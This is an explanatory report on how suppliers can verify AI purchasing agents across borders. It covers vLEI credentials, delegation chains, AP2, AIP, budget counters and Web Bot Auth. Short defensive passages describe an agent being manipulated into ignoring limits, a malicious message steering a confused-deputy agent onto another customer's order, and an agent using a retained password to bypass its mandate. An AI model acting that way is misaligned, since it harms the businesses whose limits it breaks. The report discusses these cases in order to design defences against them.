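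Common rules and the threat of removal reduce this risk. GLEIF requires two employees to approve each vLEI, checks issuers' logs for credentials they failed to report, and can end an issuer's qualification. Issuers could also share a list of rejected applicants, so that a fraudster could not keep trying other issuers. The supplier can protect itself by accepting fewer issuers for large orders, although this turns away some honest buyers.

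The cloud provider that hosts the agent could also keep the operator's name on file. The provider already bills a customer for the hosting and could verify that customer's identity at sign-up. The supplier would see only a reference number, and the provider would release the name on a lawful request, such as a court order. This is cheap and reveals little to strangers. But it does not help the supplier decide whether to ship, and the provider's customer may be a reseller that knows the real operator only by an email address. Getting the name from abroad can also be slow.

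| Design | Cost | Privacy | Agents on people's own machines | Risk of lax checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | High if staff verify every entry | Poor for individuals | Possible, but many people would probably stay out | Operators may register in the most lenient country |
| Certificate from an accredited issuer | The operator pays for the checks | Good, since only counterparties see it | Possible if issuers accept individuals | High if counterparties accept many issuers |
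| Hosting company's records | Low, because the account already exists | Good until someone obtains a lawful request | None, because there is no host | Operators may move to a host that asks few questions |

People who run agents on their own machines are the hardest to include. The automated issuer that Chan and colleagues suggest for them could issue IDs very cheaply, but automatically checking that someone controls a key or a domain does not establish who they are. For individuals, a certificate under a pseudonym might work better, with the issuer holding the real name and releasing it only on a lawful request. For companies that buy on credit, a certificate that names the company is the best of these options, because the supplier can check it before shipping.

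Innovation Labs, a division of the domain registry company Identity Digital, uses domain names instead. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that its DNSid system would tie a lasting identity for each agent to an existing domain name and back it with cryptographic proof. Innovation Labs has submitted the design to the internet's main standards body. Vint Cerf, who helped design the protocols that connect the internet's networks, joined the division's advisory council in July 2026.

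DNSid could reach many more operators than the vLEI because anyone can buy a domain in a few minutes. A domain does not prove which company is behind it, so the US operator could also use its vLEI key to sign a statement that it owns the domain.

### Whether one country accepts another's proof

In a private sale, the supplier may accept any evidence it likes, including a vLEI or a German signature, without a government's permission. Legal recognition matters more if the sale ends up in court, or if a law requires a certain kind of signature or identification.

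The EU regulates trust services, which include certificates for electronic signatures and company seals. Providers that pass a strict review can offer "qualified" services, which have special legal effects throughout the EU. A similar service from Singapore or the United States gets equal status only if the European Commission recognises it in an implementing act or the EU has an agreement with that country. An EU court cannot reject a foreign electronic signature solely because it is electronic or not qualified, but the party relying on it may have more to prove.

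These rules do not oblige anyone in Singapore to accept a German company's qualified seal. The supplier could check the seal against the EU's public lists of approved providers, but whether it has any special legal effect in Singapore depends on Singapore law.

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed business wallets, which would do for companies some of what the personal wallets do for individuals. Companies would use them to deal with each other and with public authorities. Telecompaper's *European Council adopts position on business wallet proposal* reports that the Council, which represents national governments, has agreed its position and was on track for a political agreement by the end of 2026. To strengthen cybersecurity, the Council raised the threshold for authorising wallet providers, according to Teraz.sk's *Rada EÚ prijala rokovaciu pozíciu k téme obchodných peňaženiek*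 (2026). The machine maker cannot use these wallets for its purchasing yet.

The plan was not designed for AI agents, but in February a consortium called WE BUILD, whose members include Bosch, Ericsson and Visa Europe, proposed extending the wallet framework to them. The proposal did not set out a specific technical design. Griffin and colleagues, who describe it, want the wallets to accept several kinds of identifier so that they work with organisations outside the EU. That would benefit GLEIF, but also the supplier, because a wallet that recognised only European company numbers would be of little use for identifying the US operator.

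The 2022 model law on identity management and trust services from UNCITRAL, the UN body that drafts model commercial laws, covers recognition more generally. A country that adopts it gives a foreign identification the same legal effect as a domestic one if the foreign method is at least as reliable. A public authority can approve reliable services in advance, or a court can assess a particular method after a dispute has begun. If the assessment is left to a court, the supplier has little certainty when it decides whether to ship.

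The model law has force only in countries that have adopted it, and it does not require businesses to accept any particular credential. It covers the identity of people and legal entities, so it helps an agent only by helping to identify whoever is behind it. ESCAP (2025), the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, presents the model law and the vLEI as a way to remove legal and technical barriers to proving identity across borders.

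The vLEI already avoids part of the legal problem by contract. GLEIF's rules specify which identity schemes vLEI issuers can accept, such as SingPass for a Singaporean representative, an approved EU scheme for a German one, and China's cyberspace ID for a Chinese one. The three governments therefore do not have to recognise one another's schemes. But GLEIF's rules do not bind courts or public authorities.

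### What governments ask of agents

Singapore has published more guidance on agents than most countries. In January 2026 it launched a governance framework for agentic AI, which its digital ministry describes as guidance for organisations (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). On 3 July, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published a paper called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution, so that a system can verify and record the proposed action first.

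Financial institutions are not required to follow SAFR. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) states that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate future guidance or expectations. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) likewise describes a white paper that proposes an industry-developed framework. Financial firms have tested the framework in payments, wealth management and other areas. Affinidi's *Cross-Org Agent Trust*, a page that promotes the company's identity products, wrongly calls SAFR "an enforceable requirement" for financial institutions.

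MAS went further on 19 November, when its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced plans for a common "know your agent" protocol. Financial institutions would use it to establish who an agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, and how reliable it is (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). Chia said institutions currently do not know whether an agent is acting with the customer's full authorisation. MAS has yet to develop the protocol, which is for banks and their customers' agents. It might eventually help the supplier's bank check a payment, but it would not directly show the supplier who had placed an order.

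The United States relies mostly on voluntary standards. NIST's project on agent identity may influence what companies buy, but it does not require a US operator to identify itself to a supplier abroad. Utah's digital identity programme covers state-endorsed identities for individuals, so it is at most a foundation for identifying the person behind an agent, although Affinidi counts it as part of an international move towards agent identity.

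Since 2022, China has required providers of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file details with its internet regulator, and it applied similar duties to generative AI services in 2023. These filings cover a service and its provider, not each agent a customer runs. Affinidi also names a Chinese identity framework for agents, but mentions no duty to register under it.

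The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, such as some hiring systems. An agent that buys bearings would not normally belong there. As of early December 2026, no state appears to require AI agents in general, or everyone who operates one, to register. The supplier therefore cannot treat a missing registration as a warning sign, as it could if a bank had no license.

### What the supplier could verify now

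If the order arrived this week, the supplier could confirm a fair amount about the two companies but less about how they are connected.

| What the supplier wants to confirm | Evidence it can look for | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The machine maker exists | German commercial register, LEI record | Proof that the company has anything to do with the order |
| A manager can act for the machine maker | Commercial register for directors and holders of Prokura, or a role credential | Proof for ordinary buyers, who are rarely in the register |
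| The US operator exists | State company register, LEI record | Its owners and often its officers |
| The key that signed the agent's record belongs to the operator | vLEI, or a certificate for the operator's website that covers the same key | The legal company name, which many website certificates omit |
| The operator works for the machine maker | Confirmation from the machine maker itself | A standard proof that software can check |

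The vLEI would fill several of these gaps, but the supplier cannot count on either company having one. GLEIF reports the number of LEIs every quarter by country and issuer, but gives no figure for vLEIs. A small machine maker may well not even have an LEI.

For a first order of 19,500 euros, the most reliable check is probably still a telephone call. The supplier should look up the machine maker's number independently, since the one in the agent's record may belong to a fraudster. It can ask for a managing director or a holder of Prokura, check the name against the commercial register, and request a signed letter that names the US operator, states the agent's spending limit and includes the fingerprint of the operator's public key. Later orders signed with that key, or with instance keys that it certifies, would not need another call unless the key or the operator changed.

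This might take half an hour, which is reasonable for a new customer buying on credit but far too long for the freight sub-agent, which has to make a 900-euro booking within 90 seconds.

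## Giving the agent authority that a stranger can check

The freight sub-agent could make its booking within 90 seconds if it carried signed proof that its authority came originally from the machine maker. This proof is a delegation chain, a sequence of grants in which each party passes some of its authority to the next. The carrier's software can check a chain in a fraction of a second if it trusts the key used for the first signature.

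### Acting as the user or on the user's behalf

An agent that uses a buyer's password or access token impersonates her. With delegation, the agent uses its own key and presents evidence that she authorised it, so the supplier's records show both the buyer and the agent. According to Otsuka and colleagues, agents often impersonate people because OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that one program then uses the permission at one service. If a company uses OAuth unchanged for agents, the agent either replays its user's token or gets an API key with far too much access.

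Some systems keep the secrets in a vault and give the agent only a reference to them. Anyone who steals the reference gets nothing usable, and the company can cut the agent off by cancelling the reference. But if the vault presents the buyer's own token, the supplier still cannot tell that an agent is involved.

OAuth's 2020 token exchange standard can record both parties. A program exchanges one token for another that has two separate fields. The subject field names the person or company whose rights are in use, and the actor field names whoever is using them. In the example, the subject would be the buyer at the machine maker and the actor instance 7f3a91 of the purchasing agent. A token for impersonation has only the subject field.

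If the purchasing agent passes work to the freight sub-agent, the next token can name the sub-agent as the actor and list the purchasing agent as an earlier one. Under the standard, services base their decision on the current actor and treat earlier ones as background. Reece (2026) points out in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that a service cannot verify from such a token that every step narrowed the authority, or that the subject stayed the same throughout. The service has to trust the server that issued the token, which may belong to a company it has never dealt with.

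### Three linked tokens

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extended this approach to agents. They built on OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that lets a website accept a login from another service, the OpenID provider. The buyer logs in to the provider and registers her agent there. The agent can then present three tokens:

- The user ID token describes the buyer. The provider signs it, as it does for everyday logins.
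- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It can contain just an identifier, or also the agent's abilities, limitations and links to other systems.
- The delegation token states what the agent may do and until when. The buyer signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes.

If a thief attaches the buyer's delegation token to a different agent, that agent's ID token will have a different hash, so the supplier can reject it. The delegation token can also give an address where the supplier can check whether it has been revoked. The supplier can see the limits because they are in the token. It could not see limits that were only in the agent's instructions, and an attacker might get the model to ignore them.

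South and colleagues separate the tasks an agent may perform from the resources it may use. "Order parts for spring production" is a task, while access to three named suppliers' shops is a resource limit. They recommend that ordinary software enforce the resource limits, because everyday language is too ambiguous to enforce reliably. A manager could write "buy bearings from our usual suppliers, nothing over 20,000 euros", and a language model would turn this into exact rules for her to correct and approve. She would have to check which companies the model had treated as usual suppliers and whether it had counted freight toward the limit. The paper leaves the reliability of this translation to future work.

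A supplier abroad has no reason to trust the OpenID provider if it is the machine maker's own login server. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials as an alternative that does not depend on a single provider. They expect a mixture of verifiable credentials and OpenID Connect to be the most practical, because OpenID Connect has better-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens.

### When to accept a chain

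*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) describes verification as a function that returns true or false. Its inputs are the credentials, proof that the agent controls its keys, the chain of grants, the counterparty's own policy, and recent information about revocation.

The core of such a function can be written as four conditions. Let K₀ be a public key that the counterparty already trusts, and let the chain consist of the grants G₁ to Gₙ. Each grant Gᵢ contains its recipient's public key Kᵢ, the set of actions Aᵢ that it allows, and a period of validity. The counterparty should accept action a at time t only if:

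1. Key Kᵢ₋₁ verifies the signature on each grant Gᵢ, and key Kₙ verifies the signature on the request for a.
2. Time t lies within the period of every grant, and nobody has revoked any of them.
3. A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ, which means that each grant's authority contains the authority of the next.
4. a ∈ Aₙ, which means that the last grant allows the action.

The third condition, attenuation, is that a grant may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. Suppose the purchasing agent may spend up to 1,500 euros on a freight booking and gives the sub-agent a limit of 1,000. A booking for 900 euros passes. If the sub-agent hands the job to another agent with a limit of 1,200, the chain fails, even for a booking of 900.

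A counterparty could also skip the third condition and test the action against every grant separately. This is just as safe, because an action that passes every test is within everyone's authority, and it avoids comparing two complicated sets of rules.

The sub-agent might try to delete its own grant from the chain and rely on the purchasing agent's higher limit. The first condition prevents this. Without that grant, the request must be signed with the purchasing agent's key, which the sub-agent does not have.

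*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, likewise requires services to validate the whole delegation chain and ensure that no step increases the permissions. It also requires explicit consent from whoever delegates, recommends time limits, and allows services to cap the length of a chain.

An agent can satisfy all four conditions and still do harm. Reece describes the confused deputy, an agent that is allowed to take a type of action but takes it on the wrong customer's property. If the US operator's agent serves two companies, a malicious message might lead it, while acting for one, to change the delivery address on the other's order. The supplier should therefore check that the order belongs to the principal named in the chain, and no agent in the chain should be able to alter that name.

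The chain also proves nothing about actions the agent takes without presenting it. If the agent still has the buyer's password, it can present a limited mandate for one order and use the password to place the next.

### A trust anchor in another organisation

Within one company, an administrator can install the trusted key K₀ on every system, but a carrier in Singapore has to find the machine maker's key and decide whether it is genuine. Reece treats these as separate problems. Finding a key is fairly easy, since software can download it from a website or a public directory. Confirming that the key belongs to a particular German manufacturer requires an initial check, such as the supplier's telephone call or the video meeting for a vLEI, and Reece argues that no technical mechanism can remove this need.

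But the two companies need to do this only once. When the machine maker replaces its key, it can sign the new key with the old one, so the supplier's software can verify the change. Verifying a regular customer therefore takes much less work than verifying a new one.

Reece also wants counterparties to be able to check a chain without contacting the other company's servers during each transaction. Such calls cause delays, stop sales when the server is down, and show the machine maker's systems where and when its agent is shopping. Without them, though, the supplier may miss a recent revocation.

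A requirement for human approval is particularly hard to carry across organisations. Suppose the machine maker wants a person to approve every order above 18,000 euros. Reece's draft would write this condition into the grant, and later grants could tighten but not remove it. Each approval would cover one exact action and could be used only once. Two projects have reported to Reece that they can bind approvals to exact actions, but neither can yet carry the requirement along the chain. Reece has an implementation that exercises all ten of the draft's requirements, but has not published the details.

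The draft, dated August 2026, sets out requirements but does not choose a technical solution. It concludes that no widely deployed mechanism lets a company check another organisation's chain locally while also supporting revocation and a joint audit trail.

### Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, mainly for consumers whose agents buy from online merchants. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which authorises a purchase and goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which authorises the payment and goes to the companies that process it. A mandate is open if it sets conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, and closed if it covers one final order. Older descriptions use different names, and according to FARIGATE, whose software checks AP2 payments, publicity for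 version 0.1 described intent, cart and payment mandates.

If the machine maker used AP2 to buy bearings without approving the final order, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The purchasing agent drafts an open checkout mandate for 400 bearings from either of two suppliers, and an open payment mandate with a budget. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. An employee reads the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary software with no AI model involved. She authenticates herself and the software signs the mandates with her key.
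3. The agent finds the bearings, and the supplier signs a checkout that contains the items and the price.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the supplier's checkout, so nobody can swap in another order.
5. The company that holds the machine maker's payment details checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token.
6. The supplier compares the order with the conditions in the open checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks the payment. Each returns a signed receipt.

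The machine maker benefits from disclosing its budget to the payment companies but not to the supplier, which might raise a 17,000-euro quote if it knew the agent could spend 20,000 euros. The agent should also reveal only the conditions that a checker needs. If the supplier finds the mandate too vague, it can insist that the employee approve the final order herself.

An AP2 mandate can be signed with the user's own credential or by an agent provider on a list that the checker trusts. In the second case, the US operator could sign for the machine maker, so the supplier would depend on the operator's word about its own customer. This may be acceptable if the operator is well known, but it does not help a supplier that has never heard of the operator.

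The protocol is also a poor fit for the machine maker's standing arrangement. An open mandate covers one purchase, and the agent may present a second only after receiving a rejection of the first, so thirty days of buying would need a series of signed mandates. The rule against reuse applies to the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker, so another party has to enforce it. The current specification doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it excludes the freight sub-agent.

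According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, whose working groups on agent authentication and on payments will continue to standardise it. The alliance announced in April 2026 that it would develop standards for agents' interactions. Companies that build on version 0.2 should expect changes, because AP2's rules allow later versions to be incompatible.

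Mastercard's Verifiable Intent has a similar purpose. It creates a cryptographic record of what a user authorised an agent to buy. Griffin and colleagues list it as part of Mastercard Agent Pay, which has processed agents' purchases in production since December 2025. It is therefore closer to everyday use than most of these designs, but it belongs to a card payment system, whereas the machine maker buys its parts on credit and pays by invoice.

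### GLEIF's Agent Mandate Credential

The Agent Mandate Credential fits trade between companies more closely. Griffin and colleagues propose adding it below an officer's vLEI credential. A chief financial officer would issue it to the agent and set the types of action and counterparties allowed, the transaction limits and the period of validity. The agent's identifier would derive from the officer's, which would tie the agent to the officer from the start.

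In their example, a treasury agent exchanges currencies within a set limit. It sends each payment instruction to a payment provider together with the whole chain, from the company's LEI to the mandate. Before paying, the provider checks the chain, the limits and whether anything has been revoked. The agent never receives the bank login, because the provider keeps its own access to the payment system.

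GLEIF and its partners still have to define the credential's data format and a standard way for payment providers to check it. They also have not decided whether an agent may pass its mandate to sub-agents or whether an officer must issue a separate credential to each one. Their pilot proposal for supplier payments leaves out chains of several agents. If every sub-agent needed its own credential, an officer would have to sign one for each 90-second booking, which would defeat the purpose of delegating the work.

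### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents a working implementation of multi-step delegation. A standard signed token cannot change after its issuer signs it, so under OAuth only the issuing server can narrow a permission. The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses Biscuit, an existing token format that lets each holder add a signed block without contacting the issuer.

In one of Prakash's examples, a person lets an agent use search and email and spend up to 500 cents. The agent adds a block that lets a second agent use only search and spend up to 100 cents. When the second agent calls a search service, the service checks both signatures, the permissions, the expiry time and the number of delegations. Every delegation must also include a short explanation of its purpose. After finishing, the second agent can add a signed report of its results and costs, but nobody else has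 to confirm that it is accurate.

Short-lived sub-agents can use a public key as their identifier, without a domain name or registry entry. This would suit the freight sub-agent.

Prakash tested the protocol on a single computer. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. Checking a chain of five delegations took about 0.4 milliseconds with the Python software and 0.7 with the Rust version. In ten runs of a two-agent job using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP took an average of 2.35 of the 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%. The tests did not include real users or traffic between data centres, but they suggest the cryptography itself is unlikely to slow agents down.

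The security results are less impressive than they look. AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks and ordinary signed tokens rejected 400, but the 600 attempts were six attacks repeated 100 times each. The two that got past ordinary tokens were delegating too many times and leaving out the explanation, and ordinary tokens have no rule against either. The test is useful for showing that the software enforces AIP's rules, but it provides little evidence about attacks that Prakash did not think of. It also did not compare AIP with a full OAuth system.

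AP2, the Agent Mandate Credential and AIP differ most in who has to sign and how much the counterparty gets to see.

| Design | Who signs | What they sign | What the counterparty learns | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user or a trusted agent provider, then the agent | Conditions for a purchase, then the final order | The merchant sees the order and the conditions relevant to it, and payment companies see the budget | Version 0.2, with further work at FIDO |
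| Agent Mandate Credential | A company officer whose own role is certified | The agent's permitted actions, limits and counterparties | The company, the officer and the agent's limits | Proposal without a final data format |
| AIP | The person or system that starts the task, then each agent that delegates | Permissions, budget and purpose at each step | The whole chain, including earlier limits and purposes | Open-source code, no production use reported |

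The best combination for the supplier would probably be the Agent Mandate Credential's link to a verified company and AIP's method of adding sub-agents. AP2's selective disclosure would then hide the machine maker's budget from the supplier.

### From the finance officer to the freight booking

Suppose the machine maker uses such a combination. Its vLEI links the company's name to its key, and the supplier and carrier both accept GLEIF as the trust anchor. The finance officer decides that the 20,000-euro limit covers only parts and sets a separate limit for freight. The chain that reaches the carrier could look like this.

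| Signed by | Given to | Authority | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine maker | Finance officer | Purchases up to 50,000 euros each and 200,000 a month | Until 31 December 2027 |
| Finance officer | US operator, for the purchasing agent | Mandate M-2081: parts up to 20,000 euros per order, freight up to 1,500 per booking, 60,000 a month in total, with permission to use sub-agents | 08:00 on 7 December 2026 to 08:00 on 6 January 2027 |
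| US operator | Instance 7f3a91 | The same limits | Until 08:00 on 8 December |
| Instance 7f3a91 | Freight sub-agent | One freight booking up to 1,000 euros | 10:00 to 10:05 on 7 December |

At 10:02 the sub-agent requests a booking for 900 euros and signs the request. The carrier's software checks this signature and the four grants, confirming that the grants have not expired and that each limit fits within the one above it. If the price rises to 1,100 euros, the sub-agent has to go back to the purchasing agent, which can sign a new grant of up to 1,500 euros. Anything above that has to go to the finance officer.

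The operator is in the chain because it gives each day's instance a new key. Otherwise the finance officer would have to sign a new mandate every morning. But the operator could, by mistake or on purpose, pass the mandate to an instance that works for another customer, and all the signatures and limits would still be valid. The finance officer can reduce the damage by writing the mandate so that it allows bearings to be delivered only to the machine maker's own addresses.

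The carrier needs to know only that the booking is valid and who will pay, but it can also see the finance officer's name and the monthly budget in this chain. Selective disclosure could hide some of this, but the carrier would then need a cryptographic proof or a trusted checker to confirm that the hidden limits are consistent with each other.

### Six valid orders that break the limit

Even a running total that suppliers can consult does not fully protect the monthly limit. Suppose the machine maker has spent nothing this month and its purchasing agent starts three sub-agents, each with the full limits of 20,000 euros per order and 60,000 per month. Each finds two good offers at 15,000 euros each, and the sub-agents send all six orders at the same moment to different suppliers.

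Each supplier looks up the running total and finds zero. It calculates that 0 + 15,000 is well below 60,000 and accepts. Together the orders come to

3 × 2 × 15,000 = 90,000 euros,

which is 30,000 over the limit. Every order passes its own check. Attenuation does not help, because it compares each grant only with the one above it. Three grants of 60,000 euros each fit within a mandate of 60,000, but together they would permit 180,000.

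The purchasing agent could give each sub-agent a third of the budget, or 20,000 euros a month. That would cover one 15,000-euro order but not two, so the machine maker would get only three of the four orders it could afford. A sub-agent could also still overspend its share by sending two orders at once, since neither supplier would know about the other's order.

AIP does not solve this, because its budgets are ceilings for individual tokens, and Prakash leaves the total to the system that runs the agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a different system, Bounded Agents, that does track budgets, but its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time, which is not true of the six simultaneous orders.

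Griffin and colleagues distinguish a mandate's document from its state. The document, which is protected by a signature, contains the limit of 60,000 euros and can stay the same for a month. The state includes how much of the limit the agent has used. That amount can change between any two orders, so tracking it requires a shared counter.

The counter has to reserve the money before an order goes out. Let L be the monthly limit, s the amount spent, r the amount reserved and x the new order. The counter accepts the order only if

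s + r + x ≤ L,

and then immediately adds x to r. The test and the addition must be atomic, meaning that no other request can come between them. With six orders of 15,000 euros, the counter accepts four, which brings the reserved amount to exactly 60,000, and refuses the other two.

### How Provable Authority reserves the money

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, build a counter of this kind into a protocol for payments. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, which develops the system. A payment goes through these steps:

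1. The agent proposes a payment. The system puts the details into a standard form and computes a hash of them, so a different amount or bank account would produce a different hash.
2. The system checks the agent's authority, the company's policy and whether anyone has revoked a grant.
3. A ledger reserves the amount, dealing with competing requests one after another.
4. If the policy requires human approval, a person with the necessary authority approves this exact hash. The system then repeats its checks.
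5. The system issues a credential that works for this payment alone and expires within seconds or minutes.
6. Software at the payment system computes the hash again from the actual instruction, compares it with the approved one, and uses up the credential as it submits the payment.

In the paper's example, two requests for 4,000 dollars each arrive when only 5,000 remains in the agent's monthly budget. The ledger reserves money for one and refuses the other. In the machine maker's case, the finance officer could still approve the fifth order under her own authority. Her approval would not raise the agent's limit, and the sixth order would need a separate approval.

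If the connection fails when the system may already have submitted a payment, the system must find out whether the payment went through before trying again. Otherwise it could pay twice, or release a reservation for money that has already been sent.

The paper describes an architecture and reports no tests. Reserving money before spending it is an old technique, so the basic idea is probably sound. Making every payment go through the ledger is harder, since an agent that also has a company card can bypass it. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol cannot stop a fraudster from deceiving an authorised person, and that an attacker could compromise ChainIT's own systems.

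When the suppliers sell on credit, they ship first and expect payment weeks later. If the ledger reserves money only at payment, it will reject the last two payments after all six shipments have left. The ledger therefore has to reserve the money when the agent places the order.

To do this, the counter could sign a reservation that names one supplier and contains a hash of the order. The agent would get the reservation from the counter and send it to the supplier with the order. The supplier could check the signature without calling anyone, as Reece recommends. It would also have to record each reservation it accepts, so that the agent cannot use the same one twice. If it has several servers, they would need to share this record. A supplier that turns down an order should release the reservation, or purchases that never happened would gradually use up the machine maker's budget.

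Someone also has to run the counter. Griffin and colleagues list the buyer's bank, the payment network, an identity network such as GLEIF, a specialist company and the buyer itself as candidates for the wider job of checking an agent's actions. The bank would be a natural choice for counting payments, but it does not normally see orders. The US operator sees every order under mandate M-2081 and could easily run the counter, but the machine maker would then depend on the operator to enforce a limit on the machine maker's own agent. If the machine maker gave mandates to several operators under one budget, it would need a counter outside all of them. A small company might prefer to pay a specialist than keep a server running around the clock.

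## Showing the credential to a website or another agent

The purchasing agent's first contact with the supplier's web shop may be a request for the price of 400 bearings. Every web request can include a user-agent string, a line meant to identify the browser or program, but a program can put any name there. An agent that works inside an ordinary browser usually sends that browser's string, so it looks to the shop like another visitor using Chrome.

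### A signed web request

Web Bot Auth is a method for signing web requests so that a site can recognise automated visitors. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current version. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major at Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) took up the document in September, but it is still a draft. For the purchasing agent, the method would work like this:

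1. The US operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed place on its own website.
2. The agent prepares its request and signs selected parts of it. These must include the supplier's domain name and the address of the key directory. The signature also covers the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the public key and a tag that marks it as a Web Bot Auth signature.
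3. The agent sends the request with three extra lines, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the directory's address.
4. The supplier's server downloads the directory over an encrypted connection and finds the key with the matching fingerprint. It keeps a copy for later visits.
5. The server checks the signature and the times, and records the request as verified, invalid or unverified. "Unverified" means that it could not decide, for example because the directory was offline.

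The supplier needs no earlier contact with the operator, and it can leave the checking to a company such as Cloudflare.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that directory signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The supplier would still need something like a vLEI to establish the operator's legal name and a delegation chain to show the agent's authority. The agent could send the chain in an additional signed line, but the draft leaves delegation to later documents.

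The main benefit is that the supplier can recognize an operator it has dealt with before, because the directory's address stays the same when the operator changes its keys. The supplier can tell, for example, that today's visitor comes from the operator whose customers paid last month. But an operator with a bad record can move to a new address, and the draft includes nothing to prevent this, so the supplier can infer very little from an unfamiliar address.

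The supplier also has to store each key together with the address it came from. Suppose a fraudster visits under its own address, and the supplier saves its key. The fraudster then returns and signs with the same key but gives the US operator's address. A server that checks only whether the key is stored will accept the signature and attribute the fraudster's actions to the operator. The operator cannot prevent this by changing its own keys, because the server never checks the signature against them.

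The minimum signature is too weak for placing orders. It covers only the supplier's domain and the directory's address, so anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same supplier until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of up to 24 hours. A compromised server between the agent and the supplier could reuse the signature from Monday morning's price enquiry to order 4,000 bearings. To prevent this, the agent should also sign the type of request, the exact page and a hash of the order, and add a nonce. The draft makes all of these optional because most automated visitors only read pages.

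Patton (2025), also at Cloudflare, told another IETF group that he and Jonathan Hoyland feared the method might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to one encrypted connection, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection.

### How many agents sign

Companies that run agents in the cloud have been the first to sign their agents' requests. Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, which introduced a category of "signed agents" in 2025, quotes supporters at Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which rent out browsers for agents. OpenAI signs requests from its cloud-based ChatGPT agent.

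Most agents that run on people's own computers do not sign their requests. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) covers seven agents and lists four that do not sign: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet browser, and the open-source tools Browser Use and Skyvern. An agent that supports signing can still choose which requests to sign.

Nobody appears to have published the share of agents' requests that carry a signature. Meunier and Major say only that most web requests are unsigned. Agents performing tasks in a browser made up only about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, according to data from the security company Human Security reported in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. Most of the rest came from programs collecting text to train models.

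### Visa, public logs and agent cards

Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 for agents that buy from online shops. It builds on Web Bot Auth, but Visa approves the agents and makes their public keys available, so a shop can rely on Visa's approval instead of judging an unfamiliar domain. The signature includes a nonce, is valid for at most eight minutes, and shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also send details that help the shop recognise a returning customer.

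In December 2025 Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases started by agents. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, cites Visa's data in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) as evidence that such purchases went from pilot to real deployment within a year. Neither statement shows how many shops check the protocol's signatures. The machine maker pays by invoice, so Visa's approval would be useful to its supplier only as a sign that somebody had examined the agent.

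The Agent Name Service combines a domain name, a certificate and a public log. Its *Verifiable identity for AI agents* gives an example in which the agent's name is a version number followed by a domain. A registration authority checks the agent's details and enters them in the log. Other agents can check the certificate and the log entry before dealing with that agent.

The log protects against a careless or dishonest registration authority. If the authority registered a fraudster's agent under the US operator's domain, the operator could find the false entry and object. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, which lets software quickly confirm that an entry is in the log. For a log of a million entries, this takes only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. But a log does not stop the first fraudulent order, and it helps the operator only if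 someone watches for false entries.

The project belongs to the Linux Foundation's family of projects and describes its specifications as drafts under active development. Developers can already run the registration software and the log on their own computers. The project's home page offers software libraries in three programming languages but doesn't list the number of registered agents.

Agent cards are part of the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google launched in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. A card is a file on an agent's website that lists the agent's name, owner and skills, and how to log in to it. The card describes the agent that receives a request, whereas Web Bot Auth identifies the one that sends it. For example, the purchasing agent could read a freight agent's card before placing a booking with it.

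The owner writes the card, and nobody has to check it. The protocol now allows owners to sign their cards, but a signed card can still list insurance that the freight company does not have. Google counted more than 150 supporting organisations in July 2025, but this figure does not measure how many agents use the cards. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a similar self-description for agents that sign web requests, including their purpose and expected number of requests.

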